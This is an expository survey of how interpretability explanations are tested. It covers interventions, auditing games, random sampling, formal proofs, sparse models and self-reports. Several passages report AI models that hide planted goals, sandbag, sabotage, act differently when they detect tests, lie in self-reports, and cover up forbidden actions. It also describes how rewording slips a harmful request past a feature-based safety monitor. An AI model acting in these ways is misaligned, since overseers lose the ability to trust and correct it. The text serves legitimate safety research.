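An explanation is a set of claims about the subject model, so people can test it on that model without knowing how the explainer works. They can change the model's internals and check whether the result matches the explanation, or try the explainer on models whose hidden properties they already know. They can also compare its explanations with those from other explainers and from people, or have it produce a proof that an explanation is correct.

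### Three interventions on one small model

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 small transformers on a simple task. Each model receives four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and has to output the largest. It has one attention head and no neuron blocks. Their explanation of how the models do this has three parts:

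- The head attends more to larger numbers. Each increase of 1 multiplies the attention by about 3.4.
- The head copies the numbers it attends to into the output, in proportion to the attention.
- The order of the numbers makes no difference.

Given 5, 12, 40, 38, the head puts about 12 times as much attention on 40 as on 38. Thus 40 gets about 92 per cent of the total, and the model outputs 40.

Ablation removes part of a model. In these models, part of the attention score depends on a number's position in the list rather than its value. If order makes no difference, removing this part should have little effect on accuracy. When Gross and colleagues set it to zero, average accuracy barely changed, going from 99.92 to 99.93 per cent.

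A researcher could test the explanation with activation patching, by recording the head's output on 5, 12, 40, 38 and inserting it while the model processes 5, 12, 20, 18. According to the explanation, the head's output carries the largest number, so the answer should change from 20 to 40. If the answer stayed at 20, something would be wrong with the explanation.

Causal scrubbing tests a whole explanation at once. As *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) describes it, the method randomly replaces activations with others that should leave the output unchanged if the explanation is right. If only the largest number matters, the head's output on 5, 12, 40, 38 should be interchangeable with its output on 40, 3, 17, 9. A program makes swaps like this throughout the model on many inputs and measures how much worse the model gets:

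damage = average loss after scrubbing − average loss before

*On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) treats a large increase in loss, a measure of the model's errors, as a sign that the explanation is incomplete or wrong.

All three tests need access to the weights, a set of inputs, and an explanation precise enough to predict what should change. A description like "related to technology" is usually too vague. A pass shows that the explanation predicts how this model responds to these changes on these inputs. People still have to trust the choice of inputs and the code that makes the changes. An explainer that picks its own tests can pick ones it will pass, so someone else should choose them.

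Each ablation or patch takes at least one run of the subject model, and each run takes more compute as the model grows. The number of claims to test usually grows too. Testing 34 million features with a hundred runs each would take 3.4 billion runs. Causal scrubbing scales worse because, as *Causal Abstraction* (2023) points out, it intervenes on every connection in the network. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) calls it impractical for somewhat complicated explanations, because the number of paths through a network grows exponentially. If a path can go through or skip each module, ten modules make 1,024 paths. With two modules in each of its 93 layers, Kimi K3 would have about 10⁵⁶.

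### How a wrong explanation can pass

Suppose every test list ends with its largest number. The wrong explanation "the head copies the last number" would pass causal scrubbing. The program would swap the head's outputs between lists with the same last number, but those lists would also have the same largest number, so nothing would change. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) mentions confusing correlated features in this way as a weakness of the method. Random lists would expose the mistake, because the largest number comes last only about a quarter of the time.

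An explanation can also pass the test because it is too detailed. "The head's output depends on all four numbers and their order" is wrong about the order, but under this explanation no two different lists are equivalent, so the program has nothing to swap and the loss stays the same. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) compares three formal tests of this sort and ranks causal scrubbing as the most permissive.

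The result of an ablation depends on what replaces the removed part. If a neuron's activation is always 5 and later layers rely on that constant, setting the neuron to zero breaks the model even though the neuron carries no information about the input. Setting it to its average changes nothing. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) lists the replacement value, the performance measure and the reference data as choices that affect the outcome and that researchers often leave implicit. Ablation can also miss a part that matters if another part takes over its job.

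*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) audits a program for removing single attention heads from the smallest GPT-2 and recommends three precautions. Researchers should confirm what the code removes. They should use a measure that can still get worse, unlike accuracy that is already at its floor. They should also compare the result with the effect of removing other heads from the same layer, on data they did not use to choose the head.

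Patching can create an effect that the model never normally has. Suppose a layer has two neurons. The first is 1 for French text and −1 for English text, but nothing later in the model uses it. The second would affect the output, but it is always 0. A researcher takes the direction that points equally along both neurons and patches its value from a French text into an English one. The activations change from (−1, 0) to (0, 1), which switches on the second neuron and changes the output. The researcher could wrongly conclude that the model normally uses this direction to distinguish French from English. *Size-Matched Nulls* cites Makelov and colleagues, who showed that patching can activate a dormant pathway in this way. It also cites Hase and colleagues, who found that where an intervention locates a fact in a language model doesn't predict which layer is best to edit.

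### Hidden goals that researchers planted

Interventions test one explanation at a time. People can test the explainer itself by giving it a model with a hidden property they already know. In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden goal or habit, and others investigate it without being told what to look for.

Anthropic ran a well-known game of this kind in 2025. The model's goal was to please reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and Anthropic had trained it to keep this goal secret. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four teams that investigated the model found the goal, with several techniques available to them. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams identified the goal by inspecting which sparse autoencoder features were active.

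People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that could play the same game many times. The agent found the goal in 13 per cent of single runs, and often failed because it fixated on an early idea. Pooling the findings of many runs raised the success rate to 42 per cent. At 13 per cent per run, ten independent runs would include at least one success about 75 per cent of the time, so part of the difficulty may be recognising the right answer among wrong ones. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to winning. Anthropic had also used this game while developing the agent, so the 42 per cent may overstate how well it would do on a new one.

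*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether investigators could tell models that deliberately underperformed on tests from harmless models with odd habits. The investigators classified only one of five models correctly. When they could also train the models, they got two right, which is still slightly worse than tossing a coin. Taylor and colleagues caution that five models are too few to give a reliable detection rate.

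Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of Claude to sabotage work at Anthropic and compared them with two harmless versions. An auditing agent produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a person with two hours to examine the results classified all five models correctly. The agent alone had identified only one saboteur. It almost always flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual transcripts, but it lost this information when it summarised thousands of them. The person found the sabotage by reading the transcripts with the highest scores for worrying behaviour. This test was easier in one important respect, because nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

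*AuditBench*, by Sheshadri and colleagues, gives better statistics. It contains 56 models with 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to one country. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses, and only one had to be right. It succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs when it could only chat with the model, and in 58 per cent with the best tool, which has the model continue many different pieces of raw text.

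Success also depended on how the models were trained. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on the easiest group, which was trained on documents describing the behaviour. It succeeded in 22.2 per cent on the hardest group, which was trained on demonstrations and more strongly trained not to confess.

Passing a test like this shows that a method can find certain goals in models trained in certain ways. The test costs more for larger subject models, because someone has to train new test models of a similar size. The main assumption is that planted goals resemble the ones people are worried about.

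### Planted goals and goals that arise by themselves

There are good reasons to doubt the resemblance. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared 33 models trained to have planted behaviours with the same models before that training. The researchers averaged the difference in activations over the first five tokens of random web text. This difference often revealed the planted behaviour, even though the text was unrelated to it. One model had learned false facts about baking cakes. When the researchers steered it with this difference and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it wrote about cake baking.

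An agent with access to these differences identified the general subject of the training more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models, and identified specific details over 30 times better. Minder and colleagues suspect the trace is a form of overfitting to a narrow set of examples. Mixing unrelated text into the training mostly removed the trace. A goal that develops gradually over a model's ordinary training might not leave such an obvious one.

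Szablewski and colleagues used seven training methods to give small models the same three harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to military matters. The two base models had only about a billion weights each. The training was adjusted so that all versions of a quirk appeared about equally often, but some were still much easier to detect by examining the model's internals. The most realistic method, which added the quirk during a stage of the model's original training, often made it harder to find. Quirks that one model had learned from another's output were usually harder still. No training method consistently made quirks easiest to detect.

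Unrealistic training can also make a behaviour harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, retrained 80 of the *Pando* models, whose original training had damaged their ability to hold a conversation. The models that regained the most general ability tended to become easier to read with the logit lens, a simple tool that translates activations from the middle of a model into tokens. A planted behaviour can therefore be either too easy or too hard a test. Taylor and colleagues note that a model trained directly to underperform may be harder to catch than one that came to underperform by accident.

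A method's success rate on planted goals is therefore not an estimate of its success rate on natural ones. Failures may be more informative, because a method that misses most planted goals offers little reassurance when it finds nothing in an ordinary model. Testing a method on models trained in many different ways, as Sheshadri and colleagues recommend, at least shows how much the result depends on the training.

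### Agreement between explainers

Nobody knows the correct description of most features in advance, so researchers might run several explainers and accept a description when all the explainers' descriptions agree. But explainers can make the same mistakes, so each extra one adds less evidence than it seems to.

Suppose that misleading example texts fool every explainer on 5 per cent of features, and that each explainer also makes independent mistakes on 5 per cent of the rest. With n explainers, the chance that all of them are wrong about a feature is:

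all wrong = c + (1 − c) × eⁿ

Here c is the rate of shared mistakes and e is the rate of independent ones. The table compares this case with explainers that are just as accurate individually but never share a cause of error.

| Number of explainers | All wrong, independent mistakes | All wrong, some shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.75% | 9.75% |
| 2 | 0.95% | 5.24% |
| 3 | 0.09% | 5.01% |
| 5 | 0.0009% | 5.00% |

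A second explainer helps, but with more than two the number stays at about 5 per cent. Each extra explainer takes as many resources as the first, so it is better to make the explainers differ. For instance, one could read different texts, or use interventions instead of texts.

People probably share fewer mistakes with language models than the models share with each other, but they miss things too. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, a 2026 study of errors in tests for AI agents, compares corrections by experts with those by five language models. In one test, all five models noticed that the reference solution left out two samples without any mention of this in the instructions, which the experts missed. In another, the experts added a formatting rule that the grader didn't need. When a person and an explainer disagree, the case is worth rechecking before deciding that the explainer is wrong.

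### Checking a random sample

People can also check some of an explainer's labels at random. Suppose a reviewer examines 1,000 labels and finds no mistakes. If a share p of all the labels were wrong, the chance of this happening would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. To find the largest share that is still plausible, set this chance to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

So with 95 per cent confidence, no more than about 0.3 per cent of the labels are wrong. For the 34 million features in the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, that still allows about 102,000 wrong labels. Larger samples help, but slowly:

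| Labels checked, all correct | Share that could be wrong | Wrong labels out of 34 million | Hours at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 1 million | 17 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 102,000 | 167 |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 10,200 | 1,667 |
| 100,000 | 0.0030% | 1,020 | 16,667 |

If the reviewer found three mistakes among the 1,000, the limit would rise to about 0.8 per cent, or more than 260,000 labels.

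Checking a sample of a thousand labels limits the percentage that could be wrong about as tightly for a dictionary of 340 million features as for one of 34 million. Sampling is therefore one of the few checks that need not take more work as the subject model grows. But the same percentage of a larger dictionary is more labels, and keeping the number that could be wrong fixed would require a proportionally larger sample.

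The calculation also assumes that the reviewer recognises every mistake. If the reviewer misses half of them, up to 0.6 per cent of the labels could be wrong.

Checking a random sample of labels is a good way to estimate how often an explainer is wrong, but it is unlikely to find a single dangerous mistake. Suppose one wrong label among 34 million hides a feature that the model uses to deceive people. A random sample of 1,000 labels has a one in 34,000 chance of including it. To have a 95 per cent chance, the reviewer would have to check 95 per cent of the labels.

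It is safer for reviewers to start with the features whose suppression changes the subject model's output most, because that ranking doesn't depend on the explainer's labels. If they start with labels that mention deception, they will miss a dangerous feature that the explainer has labeled "punctuation". Measuring the effects takes at least one run of the subject model per feature, and it could still miss a feature that matters only in rare situations.

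### A proposal with five layers

In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues propose combining several of these checks into five layers of safeguards:

1. **Human sampling:** Experts review a random share of the explanations, for example 5 per cent, covering different kinds of feature and levels of difficulty. They aren't told which ones come from the random sample, which ones an automated check has flagged, and which ones have already passed other tests.
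2. **Consistency and causality:** The system explains the same thing several times, with different settings or explainers, and sends inconsistent answers for review. Interventions test a share of the explanations, and auditors keep track of how many fail.
3. **Attempts to fool the system:** Auditors build features or mechanisms designed to produce a wrong explanation, and see whether the explainer falls for them.
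4. **Error rates:** The explainer reports how confident it is, auditors measure its accuracy on cases with known answers, and every set of findings comes with an estimated error rate.
5. **Rules for regulators:** Regulators treat an automated explanation as a hypothesis until a person or an intervention has confirmed it. They require reproducible results, re-evaluate earlier findings when the explainer or the subject model changes, and don't extend conclusions beyond what someone has validated.

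Reviewing 5 per cent of 34 million labels would take one person about 140 years at ten minutes each, and any particular label would still have a 95 per cent chance of going unchecked. A few thousand labels would be enough to estimate the error rate, and the time saved would probably be better spent trying to fool the explainer. The consistency check sends only disagreements to a person, so it lets shared mistakes through, as described above. The rule about changes to the subject model is easy to overlook, but it is important because even a little extra training could make an old explanation wrong.

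### Proofs from an untrusted source

It takes some work to find two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051, but anyone can check that 83 × 97 is correct without knowing how a person or program found it. Similarly, finding a formal proof may take great ability, but each step is simple enough for a short program to check. An explainer that nobody trusts could therefore supply a proof about the subject model. People would need to trust only the checking program and read the statement that the explainer had proved.

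*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes how to turn an explanation of a neural network into a guarantee of this kind. A verifier program receives the weights and the explanation and returns a number b:

b = verifier(weights, explanation), with b ≤ the model's true accuracy

In the version by Gross and colleagues, a mathematical argument shows that b can never exceed the true accuracy, whichever model the program runs on. People have to check this argument only once. A wrong explanation can make b too low to be useful, but the guarantee still holds. For example, if an explainer claimed that the models output the smallest number instead of the largest, the verifier would return a very low bound.

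Gross and colleagues tried 102 ways of proving how accurate their 151 small transformers are. The simplest ignores the explanation and runs the model on all 64⁴ possible lists, or about 16.8 million. The others use parts of the explanation to save work:

| Method | Guaranteed accuracy, average | Calculations |
|---|---|---|
| Try every list | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Try only lists with at most three different numbers | 95.31% | 34 million |
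| Also treat much smaller numbers as a group | 70.2% | 2 million |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding up effects | 34.9% | 2 million |

The second method relies on the fact that if one of these models is right on all of a set of simpler lists, it must also be right on the original list. For 5, 12, 40, 38, the simpler lists contain only 40, 38 and one of the other numbers, such as 5, 5, 40, 38 and 12, 12, 40, 38. Using them cuts the calculation by a factor of about four million and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points.

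The third method uses the fact that the head pays little attention to numbers far below the largest. It assumes the worst about all of these numbers as a group instead of checking each one. This takes about a sixteenth of the calculation, but the guarantee falls to 70.2 per cent. The models are equally accurate in every row, so the lower figures reflect how much the proof leaves unexplained.

Gross and colleagues compare a proof to a pessimistic ablation. An ordinary ablation replaces the unexplained parts of a model with zeros or averages and measures accuracy on some inputs. A proof in effect gives those parts the worst possible values and covers every input. A wrong explanation that passes an ablation test therefore can't produce a good bound from a short proof. Among proofs of the same length, those based on more faithful explanations gave better bounds.

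### Small errors that add up

Assuming the worst case is also the main problem with proofs. Gross and colleagues tried to simplify several of a model's matrices, each with only a small error. The proof had to assume that these errors combined in the worst possible way, so its upper bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the resulting guarantee useless.

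This gets worse as models get deeper. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) gives a rule for how the limit grows from one layer to the next:

new limit = K × old limit + error added by this layer

K is the most a layer can magnify a difference in its input. Suppose K is 2 and each layer adds an error of 0.01. The total error is then at most 0.01 after one layer and about 10 after ten layers. After 93 layers, the number in Kimi K3, the limit is about 10²⁶. In practice many errors would cancel or fade, but we can't assume this in a proof without a reason. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short reason that people could understand. They suggest settling for estimates of what typically happens, which is close to what ARC is attempting.

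People also had to write a new proof by hand for every model and task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* shows how a program could in principle build these proofs from a crosscoder, which is like a sparse autoencoder that covers many layers at once. In a test on a model with 33 million weights that writes children's stories, the errors were too large for a useful guarantee about the whole model, but the method gave meaningful bounds for individual neuron blocks. Part of the error arises when several features act on the same neuron. Extra training reduced this overlap, raising the strongest feature's average share of a neuron's input from 30 to 60 per cent with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy.

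Ladner and Althoff (2026) try to prove something narrower. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, they calculate how far a sparse autoencoder or transcoder could depart from the subject model if someone replaced words in the input with synonyms. In one of their examples, a request about cultivating a pathogen activates features for pathogens. After a small rewording, the strongest features are about workplace culture, so a safety monitor that relied on them would let the request through.

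They retrained an autoencoder for one layer of GPT-2 with such changes in mind, which lowered the limit on its error by about 90 per cent. Even so, they could guarantee the survival of only two or three of the 20 strongest features after a change of wording. GPT-2 may be part of the cause, since replacing a single word with a synonym changed its next-token prediction 21 per cent of the time. The guarantee also covers only one layer at a time, because the verification software can't yet handle a whole language model.

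*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses a solver, a program that searches systematically for contradictions, to check whether a simple explanation and a circuit give the same answer on every input in a stated range. If they don't, the solver returns an input on which they differ, and anyone can run that input to see the mistake. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) aims to prove that a finding from one input also holds for similar inputs, and notes that the most exact verification methods scale poorly to attention layers. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) reviews the work of Gross and colleagues and a method for finding circuits with proven properties, and notes that both are still limited to small models.

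Even a proof about a large model would cover only the property someone had stated. The 95.31 per cent guarantee concerns accuracy on random lists. It allows nearly 790,000 wrong answers out of 16.8 million, on any lists, so a model made to fail on 1, 2, 3, 4 could have the same guarantee. People could rule this out by asking for a proof about that list, but they would have to think of it first. Defining "honest" for a verifier is also much harder than defining "the largest of four numbers".

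## Models built to be understood, self-reports and narrower goals

Proofs about a neural network become weaker as the network gets larger and its parts interact more. As alternatives to better explanation methods, researchers can train a network whose parts interact less, ask the model to explain itself, or try to understand only as much as a particular purpose requires.

### Forcing most weights to zero

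In an ordinary transformer, a neuron reads from and writes to nearly every number in the running list, so the circuit for even a simple task can spread over many parts. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained models at OpenAI with few of these connections. After each training step, a program keeps the largest weights in every matrix and sets the rest to zero. For example, keeping half of the weights 0.9, −0.05, 0.4 and 0.02 would leave 0.9, 0, 0.4 and 0. The program keeps all the weights at first and fewer as training goes on. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is left, so a neuron that could have read 2,000 numbers reads about two.

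The team trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. For every task, a second program looked for the smallest circuit that still did the task well when all other parts of the model were frozen at their average activations. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predict code equally well. Removing only the circuit badly damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

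One task is to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quote mark that opened it. The whole circuit has nine connections and works like this:

1. A "quote detector" neuron has a positive activation on both single and double opening quote marks.
2. A "quote type classifier" neuron has a positive activation on double quote marks and a negative one on single quote marks.
3. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening quote mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the text, which makes the matching quote mark more likely.

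A person can go through all nine connections unaided, so explaining this one behaviour doesn't require another model that would itself need explaining. The program that found the circuit doesn't need explaining either, because researchers can test its result by ablation. Gao and colleagues still consider this kind of ablation an imperfect test, and think full confidence requires some version of causal scrubbing.

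Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. The model marks every opening bracket and averages the marks over all the tokens so far. Suppose each mark counts as 1. In ten tokens, a flat list with one opening bracket has an average of 0.1, and a nested list with two has an average of 0.2. But if the nested list is 40 tokens long, its average is only 0.05, so the model should mistake it for a flat list. The model does make this mistake, and so do ordinary models of similar ability. This is better evidence than a high explanation score, because the explanation predicted a failure on inputs that nobody had used to find the circuit.

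These were favourable cases. The team chose circuits that looked simple, and each took about a day of a researcher's time. The researchers also knew which task they were trying to explain. The main parts of the quote circuit have only 41 connections to the rest of the model, so someone might be able to trace the circuit without knowing the task. The main parts of the bracket circuit have 283, and Gao and colleagues think it would be hard to trace that way. Needing to know the task in advance is a drawback for safety work, which has to find behaviours that nobody has anticipated.

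### What sparse models cost

For a model of fixed size, removing more weights makes the circuits simpler but the model less capable. A wider model with the same number of nonzero weights is more capable and has simpler circuits, since there are more places for its connections to go and fewer of them per neuron. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. If an ordinary model took a week to train, a sparse one would take between two and 19 years on the same hardware. Better training methods could reduce the computing needed, for example by reviving the many neurons that stop activating, but Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models ever to approach the efficiency of ordinary ones.

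They also had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Kimi K3 has at least 30,000 times as many. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, a follow-up from July 2026, still used models this small. It examined one of OpenAI's coding models and a sparse model that writes simple stories, and found that a substantial fraction of their nonzero weights could be explained one at a time. This was not true of ordinary models, where a single weight can contribute to many circuits in different ways.

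Since nobody is likely to build a frontier model like this, Gao and colleagues also tried using a sparse model to explain an ordinary one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges", small networks that translate its activations into those of the ordinary model and back. When they changed the sparse model's representation of the quote type from double to single and used a bridge to apply the change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to write a single quote mark. A similar test with colons and line breaks had a weaker effect.

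When bridges connect a sparse model to an ordinary one, the sparse model is again an explainer, and it could match the ordinary model's activations while computing them differently, as a transcoder can. Steering the ordinary model tests this directly, but so far this has been done only on four-layer models and for two simple tasks. The team suggests training bridged models on a narrow but important range of behaviour, such as deception or refusals, which would take fewer resources than explaining everything a frontier model does. They expect the circuits for complex behaviour to be very large, and people may need automated methods to understand them. They also accept that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

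### Asking the model about itself

Anyone who can chat with a model can ask it why it gave an answer, even without access to its weights. Barez and colleagues call this approach introspective interpretability. It relies on the privileged access hypothesis, that a model may be able to use information about its own internal states that is hard to recover from outside.

A correct self-report is not enough to show that a model can introspect. A model that has just read its own cautious answers in the conversation might correctly report that it tends to avoid risks, but any other model could infer the same from those answers. A better test is to give a second model the same information and see whether the first still describes itself more accurately than the second describes it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025) reports evidence that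 language models can introspect on their internal states.

Training can improve self-reports. In their survey, Barez and colleagues describe models that learned to report their objectives, their tendencies and even the changes that training had made to their weights. Models trained to disclose hidden objectives did so with high accuracy. Barez and colleagues take this as a sign that some bad self-reports result from current training methods rather than from a fundamental limit. However, learning to describe internal processing honestly can make a model less capable in general. As with other explainers trained on known answers, the honesty may not extend to cases that people cannot check.

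Without such training, a model may make up a plausible account, which researchers call confabulation. For example, a model that adds 36 and 59 along two separate paths, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does, could still reply that it added 6 and 9 and carried the one, because people explain addition that way in its training texts. Rewarding models for helpful replies may make the problem worse, since a convincing explanation seems helpful whether or not it is true.

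Self-reports also depend on the wording of the question. Barez and colleagues cite work in which models gave contradictory explanations when researchers reworded the question and tended to agree with whatever hypothesis the question suggested. Models can give wrong explanations with high confidence. A model might also give a false explanation on purpose to conceal something.

### Why self-reports need an outside check

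Relying on a model to explain itself is circular. People who don't know whether to trust the model can't use its explanation to decide, because whatever is wrong with the model may also affect the explanation.

Barez and colleagues recommend four ways to validate a self-report, and they differ in how far they get outside this circle:

- Rewording the question and repeating it shows whether the answer is stable. A model that always confabulates in the same way, or lies consistently, would pass.
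- Comparing the model's stated confidence with its record of correct explanations requires some other way of knowing which explanations were correct.
- Comparing the report with the results of sparse autoencoders, probes or circuit discovery brings in outside evidence, along with the errors of those methods.
- Intervening on the model tests the report most directly. If the model attributes its answer to a certain feature, ablating that feature should change the answer.

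In the addition example, suppressing the feature for numbers ending in 6 changed only the last digit of the answer. This supports the two-path account, but it refutes the carrying account only if that account predicts a different result. The researcher has to find an experiment for which the two accounts predict different results, and the model's report could help them find it.

In the *Pando* experiments, a model's own explanation was the best source of information only when the model had learned to explain itself truthfully. Someone who saw only the explanations would not have known which models had learned to do so. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend using self-reports to suggest hypotheses and decide what to examine first, but not to rule out a hidden goal or when the model has a strong reason to lie.

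### The case for a narrower goal

The third response to scale is to give up on explaining the whole model. In December 2025, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer models. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) propose working directly on problems that matter for the safe development of very capable AI, and measuring progress by results.

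They do this with proxy tasks, which are problems researchers can test on current models that resemble those they expect to face later. The auditing games described earlier are an example. Researchers should try the simplest methods first, such as prompting the model or reading its written reasoning, and develop complicated ones only if those fail. Curiosity-driven research still has a place, but the team recommends limiting the time spent on it and using a proxy task to check whether the findings are real.

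Nanda opened a talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, with a case from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved differently when it detected signs that it was being tested, which made its results on safety tests hard to interpret. Researchers found a direction in its activations that they could use to suppress this awareness, and then tested the model again. Their goal was narrower than explaining how the model recognises a test, but they still needed to know that the steering had suppressed the recognition and hadn't also made the model behave better for some other reason.

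The change also reflects doubts about whether the larger goal is achievable. According to the introduction to Robert Wiblin's 2025 interview with him, Nanda considers the field's most ambitious vision "probably dead" and sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott reject the project more broadly in their 2025 AI Frontiers commentary, "The misguided quest for mechanistic AI interpretability". Technical work such as *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) has since cited the commentary.

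Supporters of interpretability can point to practical benefits of partial understanding. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a post from Stanford, reports that researchers built a record-setting image classifier using their 2013 method for finding which parts of an image affect a network. It also reports that the discovery of induction heads led to better designs for a different kind of language model. These examples counter the complaint that interpretability has never been useful, but they don't show that anyone can explain a large model completely.

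### The case for full understanding

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao argues that the larger goal is still worth pursuing. Gao compares testing a model from the outside to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each test gives little information, and the overall picture can be misleading. A proper debugger shows what the program is doing and often reveals several wrong assumptions at once. Seeing inside a model in this way would be especially useful if the model were scheming, since its behaviour might look the same as an honest model's.

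Gao's other main argument is that future models will probably be very different from current ones, and if people don't know why a safety method works, they won't know when it will stop working. Barez and colleagues add that partial understanding can't rule out a hidden failure in the unexplained part of the model.

To show progress, Gao compares the sparse circuits with the IOI circuit that researchers found in GPT-2 in 2022. The older circuit has more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, over 1,500 in total, and leaves out the neuron blocks. The newer ones use about half a dozen channels and neurons for tasks of roughly similar difficulty. But the newer models were built to have simple circuits, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well researchers can now explain models that weren't, as Gao partly acknowledges.

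Gao says every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests researchers can think of, so they have to use weaker tests and tighten them over time. The next target is a fully interpretable model about as capable as GPT-1, which OpenAI released in 2018. Gao thinks studying that model would help researchers build an interpretable GPT-2, but says full understanding might be impossible.

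One reader replied in the comments that it is. The world is very detailed, AI systems absorb much of that detail, and no person can hold all of it in mind. Looking up the relevant part of a model for each question doesn't avoid the problem, because the person would also have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model changes the answer. This is hard in large models because some parts take over when a researcher removes others, and some attention heads work against the answer the model eventually gives. The reader also asked why the goal should be called ambitious if it is only to be more confident than before.

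That is a strong objection to the idea that a person could completely understand a model, but a weaker one to Gao's research programme, which could produce better tools even if it never reached its goal. The same reader liked most of the projects and thought they were more likely than other projects to work on future systems very different from today's.

### Measuring usefulness and measuring understanding

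Another reader of Gao's post pointed out a risk in the pragmatic approach. If developers use an internal signal, such as a deception probe, to decide which models to keep or how to train them, they favour models that don't trigger the signal. Some of those models will be honest, but others will have learned to represent deception in a way the signal misses. Understanding the cause of the problem might let developers fix it without selecting or training against the signal.

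*The pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026) objects to how the pragmatic approach measures success. Methods that look inside a model require more resources than methods that don't, but both have to compete on the same tasks. The research that wins those comparisons therefore survives, and it may not be the research that produces understanding. The post considers natural language autoencoders a failure by either standard, because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to the description, and the description may contain thoughts the model never had. A commenter on the Google DeepMind post made the related point that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, least of all before inventing them.

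This argument has some merit, but a method that never beats a simple alternative on any task is hard to distinguish from one that doesn't work. Sparse autoencoders had produced many convincing examples before experiments with random weights showed that some of the scores meant little. Proxy tasks guard against that kind of mistake, but they are less helpful for judging work that might take ten years to produce useful results. The two sides disagree mostly about how much of that work to fund and whether there is time for it.

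### What laboratories now prioritise

Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in the same direction as Google DeepMind's. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team used to focus mainly on breaking models into interpretable components and describing how the components interact. Over the past year, it has prioritized research that could help with safety immediately or within six to 18 months, along with work that describes how models think at other levels of abstraction.

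One reason is that models are getting better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 does this much better than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Researchers who take the pragmatic approach try simple methods first, including reading a model's written reasoning. If that reasoning becomes less informative, researchers will have more need for methods that read activations.

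Another reason is that models have already misbehaved in serious ways. Lindsey mentions cyberattacks on real people and systems, and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what the model was thinking and what in its situation led to the decision. This is much narrower than asking how the whole model works, and investigators can often test an answer by changing the situation and running the model again. The team also studies how training generalises, because efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

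OpenAI published the work on sparse models, but Gao says the ambitious vision is a personal opinion that doesn't necessarily represent the views of the company's interpretability team.

### How the approaches compare

Barez and colleagues rate six approaches for how well they scale and how well they work if a model is trying to deceive people. Two of the six study training instead of the finished model. Developmental interpretability tries to explain how abilities form, while interpretability across time tries to predict bad behaviour early enough to prevent it. For example, O'Brien and colleagues removed text about biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion weights. The models were still resistant to learning this material after 10,000 further training steps on 300 million tokens of it.

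| Approach | Aim | Scalability | Robustness to deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | Solve specific safety problems | High | Medium |
| Ambitious | Explain the whole model | Low | High |
| Developmental | Explain how abilities form in training | Low | Unknown |
| Across time | Predict and control what training produces | Medium | Unknown |
| Introspective | Have the model explain itself | High | Low |
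| Automated | Have programs and models do the analysis | Medium | Low |

The survey's ratings are judgements, not measurements. Ambitious interpretability is rated highly for what a complete explanation would offer, but current results come mostly from small, controlled settings, according to the survey. Self-reports get a high rating for scalability because asking a question is easy however large the model is, but checking the answer with interventions takes more computation as models grow. The low rating for automated methods seems too pessimistic for explanations that an intervention can test.
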